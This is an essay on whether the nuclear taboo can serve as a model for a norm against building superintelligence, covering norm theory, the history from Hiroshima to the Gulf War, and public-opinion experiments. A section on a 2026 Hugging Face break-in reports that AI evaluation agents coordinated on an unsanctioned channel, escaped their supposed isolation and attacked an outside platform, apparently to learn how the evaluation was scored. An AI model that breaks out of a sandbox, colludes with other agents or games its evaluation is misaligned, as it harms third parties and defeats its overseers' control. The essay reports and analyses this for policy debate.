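# The Nuclear Taboo as a Model for Norms Against Bids for Superintelligence

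## What the nuclear taboo is and what a norm against bids for superintelligence would forbid

The nuclear taboo is the widely shared belief that no country should be the first to use a nuclear weapon in war. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since, although the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the arms race in the 1980s. Deterrence, the fear of retaliation, explains part of that record. Many scholars doubt that it is the whole explanation, because nuclear states have fought, and sometimes lost, wars against countries without nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the 2007 book that did most to establish the term, Tannenwald argues that a moral prohibition has to be part of the explanation, alongside deterrence and some luck.

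Some researchers and campaigners now want a comparable restraint on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They especially oppose attempts to build it before anyone knows how to control it. It is unclear whether such attempts could become disgraceful, as the first use of the bomb did. The comparison is harder than it looks, partly because "the nuclear norm" covers several different rules and partly because people use AI constantly, whereas nuclear weapons are kept in reserve.

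### Norm, stigma, taboo, tradition

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind ought to behave. If nobody would mind a state dropping a practice, the practice is only a habit. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the standard account in international relations, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) point out that researchers can observe norms only indirectly, through the reactions and excuses they provoke. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, the explanation was evidence of a norm against mines. They also distinguish norms from conduct, since a state can break a rule that most others still hold, or refrain from something for reasons unrelated to any rule.

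Stigma is a mark of disgrace that makes others shun an act, a weapon or an actor. According to *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005), it starts when people put the thing in a separate category from objects that otherwise resemble it. For the bomb, that category was "weapons of mass destruction", which a United Nations commission defined in 1948.

A taboo is an especially forceful norm that carries a sense of danger. Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as the belief about non-use rather than non-use itself. She calls it a "bright line" because a leader who crosses it even once enters a different world. She concedes that it differs from an ordinary taboo in some ways. Hindus who observe the taboo on beef do not keep beef and practice eating it, but nuclear states own nuclear weapons and plan for their use. She thinks the label still fits because leaders have talked and acted as though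 a taboo existed.

Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that "taboo" is too strong a word. Societies punish people who break real taboos, such as those on incest and cannibalism, and most people won't even discuss the acts, whereas governments discuss nuclear use openly and reserve the right to it. Paul prefers "tradition of non-use" and explains the restraint mostly by reputation: leaders expected that using the bomb would make their country look monstrous and set a bad precedent, and each decision to refrain made the next one easier. Here "tradition of non-use" will mean the unbroken record since 1945, whatever explains it, and "nuclear taboo" the moral prohibition that Tannenwald claims to find behind it. If Paul is right, restraint can grow out of ordinary concern for reputation, and campaigners against bids for superintelligence would not need to make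 people feel horror at them.

### How a norm grows

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. It begins with norm entrepreneurs, people or groups who campaign for a rule before most others accept it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the Red Cross and tried to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medics as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs rename and dramatise issues, and some deliberately behave badly, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows to challenge the standards of conduct by which others judged them.

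If enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows. Governments then adopt the rule to keep their standing among other governments, even where nobody at home is pressing for it. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put the threshold at about a third of all states. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to spread to twenty countries, and some forty-eight more adopted it within the next twenty years. Sixty states supported the ban on anti-personnel mines in May 1997, and about twice as many did by December. The last stage is internalisation, when people stop debating the rule, as they mostly have with the rule against shooting medics.

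Many norms never reach a tipping point, including the one promoted by the temperance movement, which shared many organisers with the suffrage movement. Finnemore and Sikkink collect several explanations from other scholars, who argue that rules spread better when they are clear and specific, resemble something people already accept, or protect innocent people from bodily harm where the chain from cause to injury is short. Richard Price, who studied the prohibition on chemical weapons, disagrees that such features are decisive, arguing that gas is no more terrible than weapons that remain legal. If the length of the causal chain does count, a norm against building superintelligence starts at a disadvantage, since a long and disputed series of steps separates a company's decision to train a larger model from any injury.

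Which states join a norm can matter more than how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. The mine ban spread although the United States refused to sign, and Petrova, who studied the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, argues that norms can take off because great powers oppose them. That finding applies poorly to superintelligence, because very few countries could build it. Even if a hundred governments without a leading AI laboratory condemned the race, they could barely slow it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company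 would catch up in around six months. The paper therefore proposes a coalition led by Washington and Beijing.

### Three nuclear norms and their AI counterparts

The nuclear taboo is a norm against using nuclear weapons, especially using them first. No nuclear-armed state has accepted a treaty that forbids their use outright, and in 1996 the World Court declined to say whether such use would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. The nonproliferation norm is the expectation that states without nuclear weapons will not acquire them. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 backs this norm. It lets five states keep their weapons pending disarmament, while nearly all others promise not to acquire any. A separate norm forbids attacks on nuclear installations because an attack could release radiation, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions partly protects nuclear power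 stations.

These norms can conflict. A government that bombs a rival's reactor to enforce the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons breaks the norm against attacking nuclear installations.

| Act | Nuclear norm | Candidate norm for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use | No first use of nuclear weapons in war | No deployment of AI that its makers cannot control |
| Acquisition | No new nuclear-armed states | No building of superintelligence |
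| Attack | No strikes on nuclear installations | No strikes on AI facilities: the data centres, with their power supply, that train or run AI |

The columns match less well than the table suggests. The nuclear taboo depends on the gap between having a weapon and using it, since a state can build a bomb and leave it in a bunker for fifty years. Developers train AI models in order to run them, and a norm that applied only at deployment might come too late. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that people could stop an AI system with hostile or careless goals only before it became superintelligent. People would therefore have to rely mostly on the norm against building superintelligence, which is closer to nuclear nonproliferation than to the better-known taboo on use.

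The norm against building also needs a line that outsiders can recognise. Scher and colleagues define theirs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs alone. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The ban would therefore cover models well short of the superintelligence people fear, including models like DeepSeek-R1 that millions had used without alarm. That may be sound engineering caution, but breaking such a limit is poorly suited to provoking moral revulsion.

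Their plan also provides for disrupting superintelligence projects if other pressure fails, which puts the norm against building superintelligence in conflict with any norm against striking AI facilities. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states deter one another's projects by threatening sabotage, creates the same conflict.

### What counts as a bid, and whether bids are dangerous

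Writers define superintelligence differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares it with humans only in economically relevant domains, while Scher and colleagues include every cognitive task. Rendall and colleagues distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive work about as well as the most competent people. A bid for superintelligence is a deliberate effort by a company or state to build it, especially ahead of rivals and without proven means of control. This definition depends heavily on intention. A laboratory that improved its models year after year without announcing the goal could also end up building superintelligence, and it would be much harder to shame than one that stated the goal in its mission statement.

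The best-known attempt to create a norm against such bids is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published in October 2025. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal study, reports that some 68,000 people had signed by late 2025. A guest commentary for RUSI, the British defence think tank, urges Britain to take the lead and prohibit superintelligence as a security threat.

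Some people think bids for superintelligence are dangerous for reasons besides loss of control. Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race between the United States and China: a country that starts the race may lose it, fear of a sudden shift in power may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI it builds. Only the last is new, since the first two also existed in the Cold War. Rendall and colleagues add that racing makes loss of control more likely, because building AI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely.

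Others think the race is worth winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to get safety right and let Washington set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. That same year, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if China did nothing as it fell behind and the American government used its lead to improve safety, which the Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting to do.

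Others doubt the premise. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of it, and he expects countermeasures to blunt even a superintelligent attack on a rival's nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. A moratorium might also appeal to governments that do not share the fear of extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to challenge the assumption that pausing runs against a state's own interest.

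### The nuclear analogy in AI research

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Some look at the years around 1945, when scientists and governments first tried to control the new technology. Others borrow strategic ideas such as deterrence, or treat the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for a world AI body. The newest group draws on the licensing of nuclear power for lessons about domestic safety regulation.

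Critics say the two technologies are too different for the nuclear taboo to be a useful model. Software is intangible and much harder for inspectors to count than uranium. AI changes faster than institutions do, and private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled the bomb from the start. AI also has uses across the whole economy. And there has been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to produce agreement about the danger.

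Hatz accepts these differences but replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can provide vocabulary. MAIM, for example, reworks the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. It can also provide warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and rival countries may reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead for the same reason. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. Radical nuclear proposals widen the range of ideas that people will discuss seriously, since great powers once debated handing atomic energy to an international authority.

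The reply convincingly defends the analogy as a source of ideas and cautions, but that is not enough to support a forecast. Anyone who expects stigma to form around superintelligence because it formed around the bomb is assuming that the causes are alike, so the differences between the two cases weaken that forecast. Hatz also reports that several authors worry about relying on a single nuclear case that cannot be rerun.

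Hatz's review hardly discusses stigma. It cites about ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model and covers deterrence and verification at length, but it mentions norms only briefly, mostly as a fallback where inspectors cannot verify an agreement. This is surprising, because Tannenwald credits the taboo largely to protesters and non-nuclear states who had neither inspectors nor missiles. Other works make explicit arguments about stigma. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that two centuries of stories since *Frankenstein* have already prepared people to feel moral disgust at AI, so campaigners need not create it from nothing. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that an executive who merely suggested building nuclear power plants without safety standards would risk ruin, but that companies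 and governments will still do disgraceful things if they think they can do them in secret.

### Five questions for every case

We can compare poison gas, gene-edited babies and data centres by asking the same five questions about each. Most of these questions follow from Finnemore and Sikkink's account.

1. What act is forbidden? Anyone can recognise the first use of a nuclear weapon in war. A bid for superintelligence needs a definition, and people will argue over it.

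2. Can others see it? No state could explode an atomic bomb over a city unnoticed. A forbidden training run could take place in the same building as a permitted one.

3. What does restraint cost? A country that never fires its nuclear weapons keeps their deterrent value. Scher and colleagues admit that a halt to AI development would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets.

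4. Who condemns it? Disapproval from a rival, an ally, a professional body or the public does different work. Polling for the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but a norm among states needs governments, and the critical ones above all.

5. What happens to violators? Written rules help here, because they tell everyone what counts as a breach and let states coordinate a penalty, as they did with the sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. For the nuclear taboo itself the answer is unknown: no one has broken it since it formed.

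## Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the making of the nuclear taboo

When American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, hardly anyone in Washington thought the bombings broke a rule. By 1991, senior officials treated a nuclear strike on Iraq as something the United States did not do. In a 1999 article, Tannenwald traced this change through the war with Japan, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War. She chose these wars because the United States could have used nuclear weapons in each without much fear of nuclear retaliation. Where both sides can destroy each other, that fear is enough to explain why neither uses them.

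### 1945: a weapon like the others

By the summer of 1945, Allied bombers had been burning cities for years. The raid on Tokyo on 10 March killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately in Hiroshima. Most American officials saw the atomic bomb as a continuation of that campaign. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons". Most people who knew about the project had expected the bomb to be used on Germany, and when Germany surrendered they expected it to be used on Japan. Tannenwald calls the decision to use it almost a non-decision. A few scientists and officials objected, but nobody with power took up their case. Shortly after the war, about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of the bombings.

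President Truman changed his mind quickly. On 10 August, after seeing reports and photographs of the damage, he ordered a halt to further atomic bombing. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". In 1946 he gave control of the bombs to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces, and he kept the decision to use them for the president alone. Tannenwald thinks these arrangements did much to set the bomb apart from other weapons, although Truman also began the enormous build-up of the American arsenal.

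The Second World War had left two precedents for how the atomic bomb might be treated. The bombing of cities suggested that an effective weapon would be used again. But armies had used poison gas in the First World War and not on the battlefields of the Second, which suggested that a weapon could also be given up. The Franck Report of June 1945 expressed the hope that the bomb would come to be shunned as gas had been, and some officials feared that it would. As news of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, tried to play down radiation sickness, apparently to keep people from comparing the bomb to gas.

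### Korea, and the campaign to make the bomb ordinary

The Korean War began in June 1950, and within months American troops were close to defeat. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 but could do little to threaten the United States with it. Truman's senior generals objected to a nuclear strike on practical grounds. They wanted to keep the small stockpile for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and thought that if a bomb failed to turn the battle, nuclear weapons would no longer frighten anyone.

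Officials also had to consider how using the bomb would look. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that the world saw it as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". On 30 November Truman told reporters that its use was under active consideration and that commanders in the field would decide. Pauly (2010) notes in *Containing the Atom* that this was untrue, but Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to plead against using the bomb. Officials from poorer countries complained that Americans were willing to use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans. When advisers wanted to destroy a dam on the Yalu River and learned that only a nuclear weapon could do it, Truman refused. But in April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander in Korea, received authority to answer a major Chinese air attack from outside Korea with an atomic strike.

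Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons. According to minutes of the National Security Council, the president's inner committee on foreign and military policy, his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, urged colleagues to "break down this false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. On 31 March Eisenhower agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". At the same meeting Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". These minutes are Tannenwald's best evidence, because the two men resented the restriction and, speaking in private, had no reason to invent it. But the minutes do not prove that the taboo kept the bomb out of Korea. In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks collapsed, and China accepted terms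 a few weeks later.

After the Korean armistice, the Eisenhower administration tried to get nuclear weapons accepted as ordinary weapons. A policy paper of October 1953 described them "as available for use as other munitions", and in December 1954 NATO adopted plans to use them first against a Soviet invasion. Eisenhower told reporters in March 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Dulles argued in *Foreign Affairs* that new, smaller weapons need not cause vast destruction. The government also kept peace groups under surveillance and withheld information about the dangers of radiation. The effort failed, and by 1958 Eisenhower was telling his advisers that world opinion was more powerful than the new thermonuclear weapons in forcing the United States to follow certain policies.

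The United States, the strongest military power of the time, tried for years to end the norm against using nuclear weapons and failed. This gives some reason to think that a norm against bids for superintelligence could take hold without American support. But the comparison is limited, because the nuclear norm only required the United States not to use its weapons, and the country kept building them.

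### Vietnam and the Gulf

The United States had plenty of warheads during the Vietnam War and could have used them on ports, bridges and railways, but it accepted defeat by a small country that had no nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese warheads played very little part in the decision not to use nuclear weapons. Leaders did worry that escalation would bring China into the war, and that beating China might require nuclear weapons. The military chiefs thought this risk was smaller than their civilian superiors did.

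Several of those civilians had come to regard nuclear use as wrong in itself. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1964 that he could not imagine a case for it. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, saw how strong this feeling was when he briefed State Department planners in 1965. He described devices in which a nuclear explosion would only propel conventional weapons towards the enemy, including one version in which the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners rejected all of them, and Cohen concluded that setting off a nuclear explosive in anger was itself forbidden, regardless of where it happened or what it did.

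In 1969 Richard Nixon's staff planned a massive attack on North Vietnam, code-named Duck Hook, and even more secretly studied tactical nuclear strikes on its railways. Nixon cancelled the plan after huge protests that October. Tannenwald argues that he did not share the taboo but had to respect other people's belief in it. The evidence is thinner than for Korea. It comes largely from memoirs, which she describes as unusually ideological and selective, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's adviser, denied that the government ever considered nuclear use in a concrete crisis. The protesters were also marching against the war as a whole, and could hardly have been objecting to a nuclear study that Nixon was hiding from them.

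The Gulf War of 1991 shows the belief at its most settled. Iraqi troops massed in the desert, with few civilians nearby, made a good target for a small nuclear weapon. When Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said "we just don't do things like that". The administration left the threat vague in public, but according to memoirs by those involved, President Bush had decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons.

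The Gulf War was not a hard test of the taboo, because the United States was winning and had no need of the bomb. Tannenwald replies that it had such good conventional weapons partly because its leaders had spent decades looking for alternatives to nuclear ones. This is a fair point, but it only explains where the alternatives came from. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to found the theory of deterrence, was less sure that the taboo would have held. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) said he was confident that if Iraqi gas had devastated American troops and the president had felt obliged to escalate, the armed forces would have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons, because they had trained with them. Iraq did not use gas against those troops, so neither view was tested.

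### What the taboo does

Tannenwald describes three kinds of effects of the taboo. One is the regulative effect, the prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. It made first use a harder choice even for Eisenhower and Nixon, who saw nothing wrong with using the weapons first.

Constitutive effects are changes in the categories people think with and in how they see themselves. The taboo helped to create the class of "weapons of mass destruction", and not using them became part of what it meant to be a civilised country. When Sununu said "we", for example, he was describing what sort of people Americans were rather than weighing consequences.

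A taboo has permissive effects when its focus on one kind of harm makes other harms easier to accept. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition dropped about 250,000 tons of conventional bombs in 43 days. It used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon, and it wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, which indirectly caused many civilian deaths. Tannenwald argues that the stigma on nuclear weapons made all this easier to accept. A norm against superintelligence could work the same way, by making every AI system short of superintelligence seem acceptable.

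Over the four wars, the burden of proof shifted from those who doubted that the United States should use nuclear weapons to those who thought it should. In 1945 the doubters were few. By 1991 people who publicly recommended a nuclear strike risked being dismissed as cranks.

### Who made it

In her 2005 study Tannenwald credits three forces: a worldwide protest movement, the power politics of the Cold War, and states without nuclear weapons.

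The movement grew slowly. In 1949 citizens of Hiroshima defied American occupation rules to hold the first rally demanding abolition of the bomb. Some 500 million people signed a petition against it that the communist-led World Peace Council started in 1950. Mass protest outside the communist world came after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954, and it was mostly about fallout. Open-air tests were scattering radioactive material around the globe, and by July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in milk products. Protesters sailed boats into test zones, and the physician Albert Schweitzer made radio appeals. By the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders thought so. People now saw the bomb as a kind of poison as well as a very large explosive, and Groves had tried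 to prevent the comparison to poison. In a 2010 interview Tannenwald said that the movement failed at disarmament, since there was almost no disarmament until the Cold War ended, and that its great achievement was to make it impossible to think of the bomb as just another weapon.

Cold War rivalry also helped the taboo develop, for less admirable reasons. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional army and therefore less to lose from a ban on nuclear use. It regularly proposed one in the 1940s and 1950s while building its own bombs. American officials dismissed the proposals as propaganda, but many people outside the communist bloc agreed with the idea, and both superpowers felt they had to attend disarmament talks. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they also had a shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons for deterrence only.

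States without the bomb had the most to gain from a taboo on nuclear use because, unlike nuclear powers, they could not threaten to retaliate in kind. After newly independent countries gained a majority in the United Nations General Assembly, they began in 1961 to pass resolutions that equated nuclear use with crimes against humanity and called for a ban. In 1967 the United States accepted its first legal limit on nuclear use when it joined an agreement making Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In 1978 the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nonproliferation Treaty.

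Tannenwald allows that chance may have played a considerable part in the taboo's development. If Eisenhower had been president before Truman, she writes, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

### Rival explanations

From the late 1950s, when Soviet weapons began to threaten American cities, deterrence gave each superpower reason enough not to attack the other, as Tannenwald accepts. But deterrence does not explain why Britain used no nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, or why the Soviet Union used none to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. It also does not explain why China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq attacked the forces of nuclear powers, apparently without expecting a nuclear response, or why Sweden and Switzerland, which could have built bombs and had no American guarantee to protect them, chose not to.

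A broader explanation is that people in rich countries turned against war in general. The political scientists James Lee Ray and John Mueller have each argued something like this. It may account for the peace between the great powers, but it does not explain why those same powers fought many smaller wars and never used nuclear weapons in them.

Schelling explains the restraint as a convention, a rule that works because everyone recognises it, as if they had agreed to it. His argument depends on there being no other clear place to stop. By the end of the 1950s engineers could build nuclear weapons smaller than the largest conventional bombs. If armies used small ones, nobody could say which size was too large, whereas everyone understood "none". Schelling notes that people at the time compared this to a recovering alcoholic having one little drink. Throughout the 1960s the Soviet Union denied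 that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that would be useful only if it did. The convention also reached well beyond war. In the 1970s American energy experts dismissed, without discussing it, a scheme to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground.

Schelling also explains why the length of time without nuclear use matters. In 1964 President Johnson said that for "19 peril-filled years" no nation had used the atom against another. Johnson was treating that record as valuable, and as something the next use would destroy.

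Tannenwald objects that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was not self-evident. Dulles proposed a different but perfectly intelligible line, between big bombs that destroyed cities and small ones that hit armies. His proposal lost because protesters, diplomats and scientists had spent years defending the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Tannenwald's account of how people came to believe in a rule against any nuclear use is broadly compatible with Schelling's explanation of why such a rule holds once people believe in it.

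Paul (2010) disagrees more sharply. In *Taboo or tradition?*, Paul praises Tannenwald's case studies but finds it far-fetched to credit non-use largely to a taboo. Paul thinks a tradition built on reputation only partly explains non-use, and that governments can drop that tradition under enough pressure. Paul took it as a warning that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions in which they might use nuclear weapons.

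Eisenhower and Nixon fit Paul's account better than Tannenwald's, because they worried about what others would think. Sununu fits hers, as does McNamara in his later recollections. But concern for his reputation could restrain Nixon only because many other people thought nuclear use abhorrent, so Paul's mechanism needs something like Tannenwald's taboo, at least among the public. In practice, the two accounts differ on what would follow a breach. A tradition built on precedent would probably end, since the precedent would be gone, but a taboo can survive, much as people still condemn child abuse after learning that it was common in an institution they trusted. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo is more fragile than the one against child abuse, because so few states uphold it and every breach would be public.

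Her detailed evidence is nearly all American, and she admits that an open democracy is an easier case. Other countries' restraint looks similar from outside. She cites Avner Cohen, the historian of Israel's nuclear programme, who found that both moral reluctance and prudence restrained Israeli leaders in the 1967 and 1973 wars. On the Soviet Union, she can say only that it acted in Afghanistan as if nuclear weapons did not exist.

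### Did the taboo need Hiroshima?

For the most part, Hiroshima did not produce agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons, as critics of the nuclear analogy assume when they object that AI has had no Hiroshima. In 1945, 86% of Americans approved of the bombings, and their government went on to plan for more. The survivors had little influence at first. The *Presentation Speech 2024* (2024) for the Nobel Peace Prize, which went to the survivors' organisation Nihon Hidankyo, describes them as "silenced, neglected and stigmatised". By 1994, American approval had fallen to slightly over half, as people came to judge the same events differently.

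Still, the bombings themselves contributed to the taboo. Truman stopped the bombing within four days of the first attack. The State Department's warning about a "peculiar monster" came in 1950, four years before the hydrogen bomb test that set off mass protest in the West. It probably would not have been written about a weapon that had only ever exploded in a desert. Paul's account also begins with the physical effects of the bomb. The campaigners extended the horror at those effects to all nuclear weapons, including the small ones Dulles wanted to exempt, despite official resistance. According to Tannenwald, the taboo had largely prevailed by the early 1960s, so this took about fifteen years.

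It is harder to say whether some catastrophe was necessary, because there is only one case. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center writes in *Seventy Years Without an A-Bombing* (2015) that all of arms control rests on the shared mental image of the mushroom cloud. Yet much of the later fear came from tests, which showed people fallout and mushroom clouds without a war. Krepon also points out that the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon was used, led to the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The crisis frightened the leaders who had to sign the ban, and protesters had already been demanding one for years. A near miss can evidently produce a rule when both conditions hold.

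Further use of nuclear weapons would not necessarily have strengthened the stigma against them. Schelling asks what would have followed if Truman had used the bomb against Chinese troops in Korea. It might have revived the horror of Hiroshima with greater force, or it might have made the bomb look like an effective weapon that saved lives and made later presidents more willing to use it. Schelling says we do not know. He also quotes the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who noticed at the fortieth anniversary of the bombing that people were beginning to commemorate Hiroshima almost as a religious event. This commemoration took anniversaries, monuments and people who kept returning to them.

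### The Hugging Face break-in

Something like an AI near miss occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

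Alarm followed after some delay. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that safety concerns took over popular and political discussion of AI in September. Sinha attributes this to the break-in and to the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By Sinha's count, this has happened at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. The alarm has kept returning and fading, and has not yet become a norm.

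It also did not change what the most important government said it wanted. In the same month, September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. The leaders who could sign a test ban after the Cuban crisis had been badly frightened, whereas the leader whose signature would matter most in 2026 was telling other governments that the point was to win a race.

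People also disagree about what sort of event the break-in was. Sinha objects to phrases such as "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts", arguing that they present computational tools as living minds and mislead regulators. Sinha may well be right about the language, but the dispute resembles the one Dulles had with the protesters. The break-in will do little to support a norm against superintelligence if people treat it as an ordinary security failure, but if they come to see it as an early example of AI escaping human control, they will have the separate category that stigma requires.

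The main legal response so far treats the attack as a security failure. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Even if the state won its case completely, every laboratory with better safeguards would remain free to keep building towards superintelligence.

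## How well the nuclear taboo holds: surveys, crises and simulated wars

Tannenwald's case for the nuclear taboo rests mostly on what American officials said and wrote. Since 2013 other political scientists have tested the taboo with survey experiments, giving respondents slightly different versions of an invented crisis and comparing their answers. In the best-known of these experiments, a large share of ordinary Americans were willing to use nuclear weapons.

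### Two experiments on the American public

Press, Sagan and Valentino (*Atomic Aversion*, 2013) gave Americans a mock news report about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building nuclear weapons. The United States could bomb it with conventional or nuclear weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the conventional strike was half as likely to work.

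A real taboo against nuclear weapons should hold even when they would work better than the alternatives. Still, about half of the respondents turned down a nuclear weapon that doubled the chance of keeping a bomb out of al-Qaeda's hands, so they had some aversion to using it. Their reasons fit Paul's account better than Tannenwald's. According to *Atomic Aversion*, opponents of nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

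American approval of the 1945 atomic bombings had dropped to 45% by 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Americans might have come to think it wrong to use nuclear weapons or to kill civilians, or they might simply no longer feel the pressures of 1945. To find out which, Sagan and Valentino's experiment in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) recreated those pressures in an imaginary war. Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can push on to Tehran, which is expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender.

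Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* reports that 59% of respondents backed the strike in a version of the scenario where the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians. When it would kill two million, 60% approved, Sagan told Stanford News (2017). Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were especially willing. Since raising the deaths twentyfold made almost no difference, the result counts against a taboo on killing civilians as much as against a taboo on the bomb. But the scenario told respondents that the strike would end the war and save the soldiers, which no adviser could honestly promise a president.

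The same public dislikes nuclear weapons in general. Mitchell's *New Poll Finds More Americans Question Atomic Bombings of 1945* reports a 2025 survey in which 69% of Americans said that the development of nuclear weapons had made the world less safe and 10% said it had made the world safer. Evidently, we cannot predict from this general dislike what people will accept when restraint has drawbacks. This is a reason for caution about the Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence, which does not show how many of those who wanted to wait would still say so if they believed that China would otherwise build it first.

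### Studies that found more restraint

Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) used a different design in *Too brutal for war* and got a different answer. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 Americans about a conflict in which China and Russia were fighting Japan over resources in the East China Sea. The United States was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian factory that made weapons for warships. Each respondent chose one possible strike from each of ten pairs. The strikes varied at random in the weapon used (cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear), the chance of success (95% or 65%) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

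Respondents liked cyber attacks best and nuclear strikes least. When a nuclear strike was likely to work and a non-nuclear alternative had only moderate odds, 76% chose the alternative. Respondents said deaths mattered most, but their answers suggest that the weapon mattered at least as much. Making a strike nuclear instead of conventional lowered approval by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered it by about 0.6, and raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% increased it by about 0.2.

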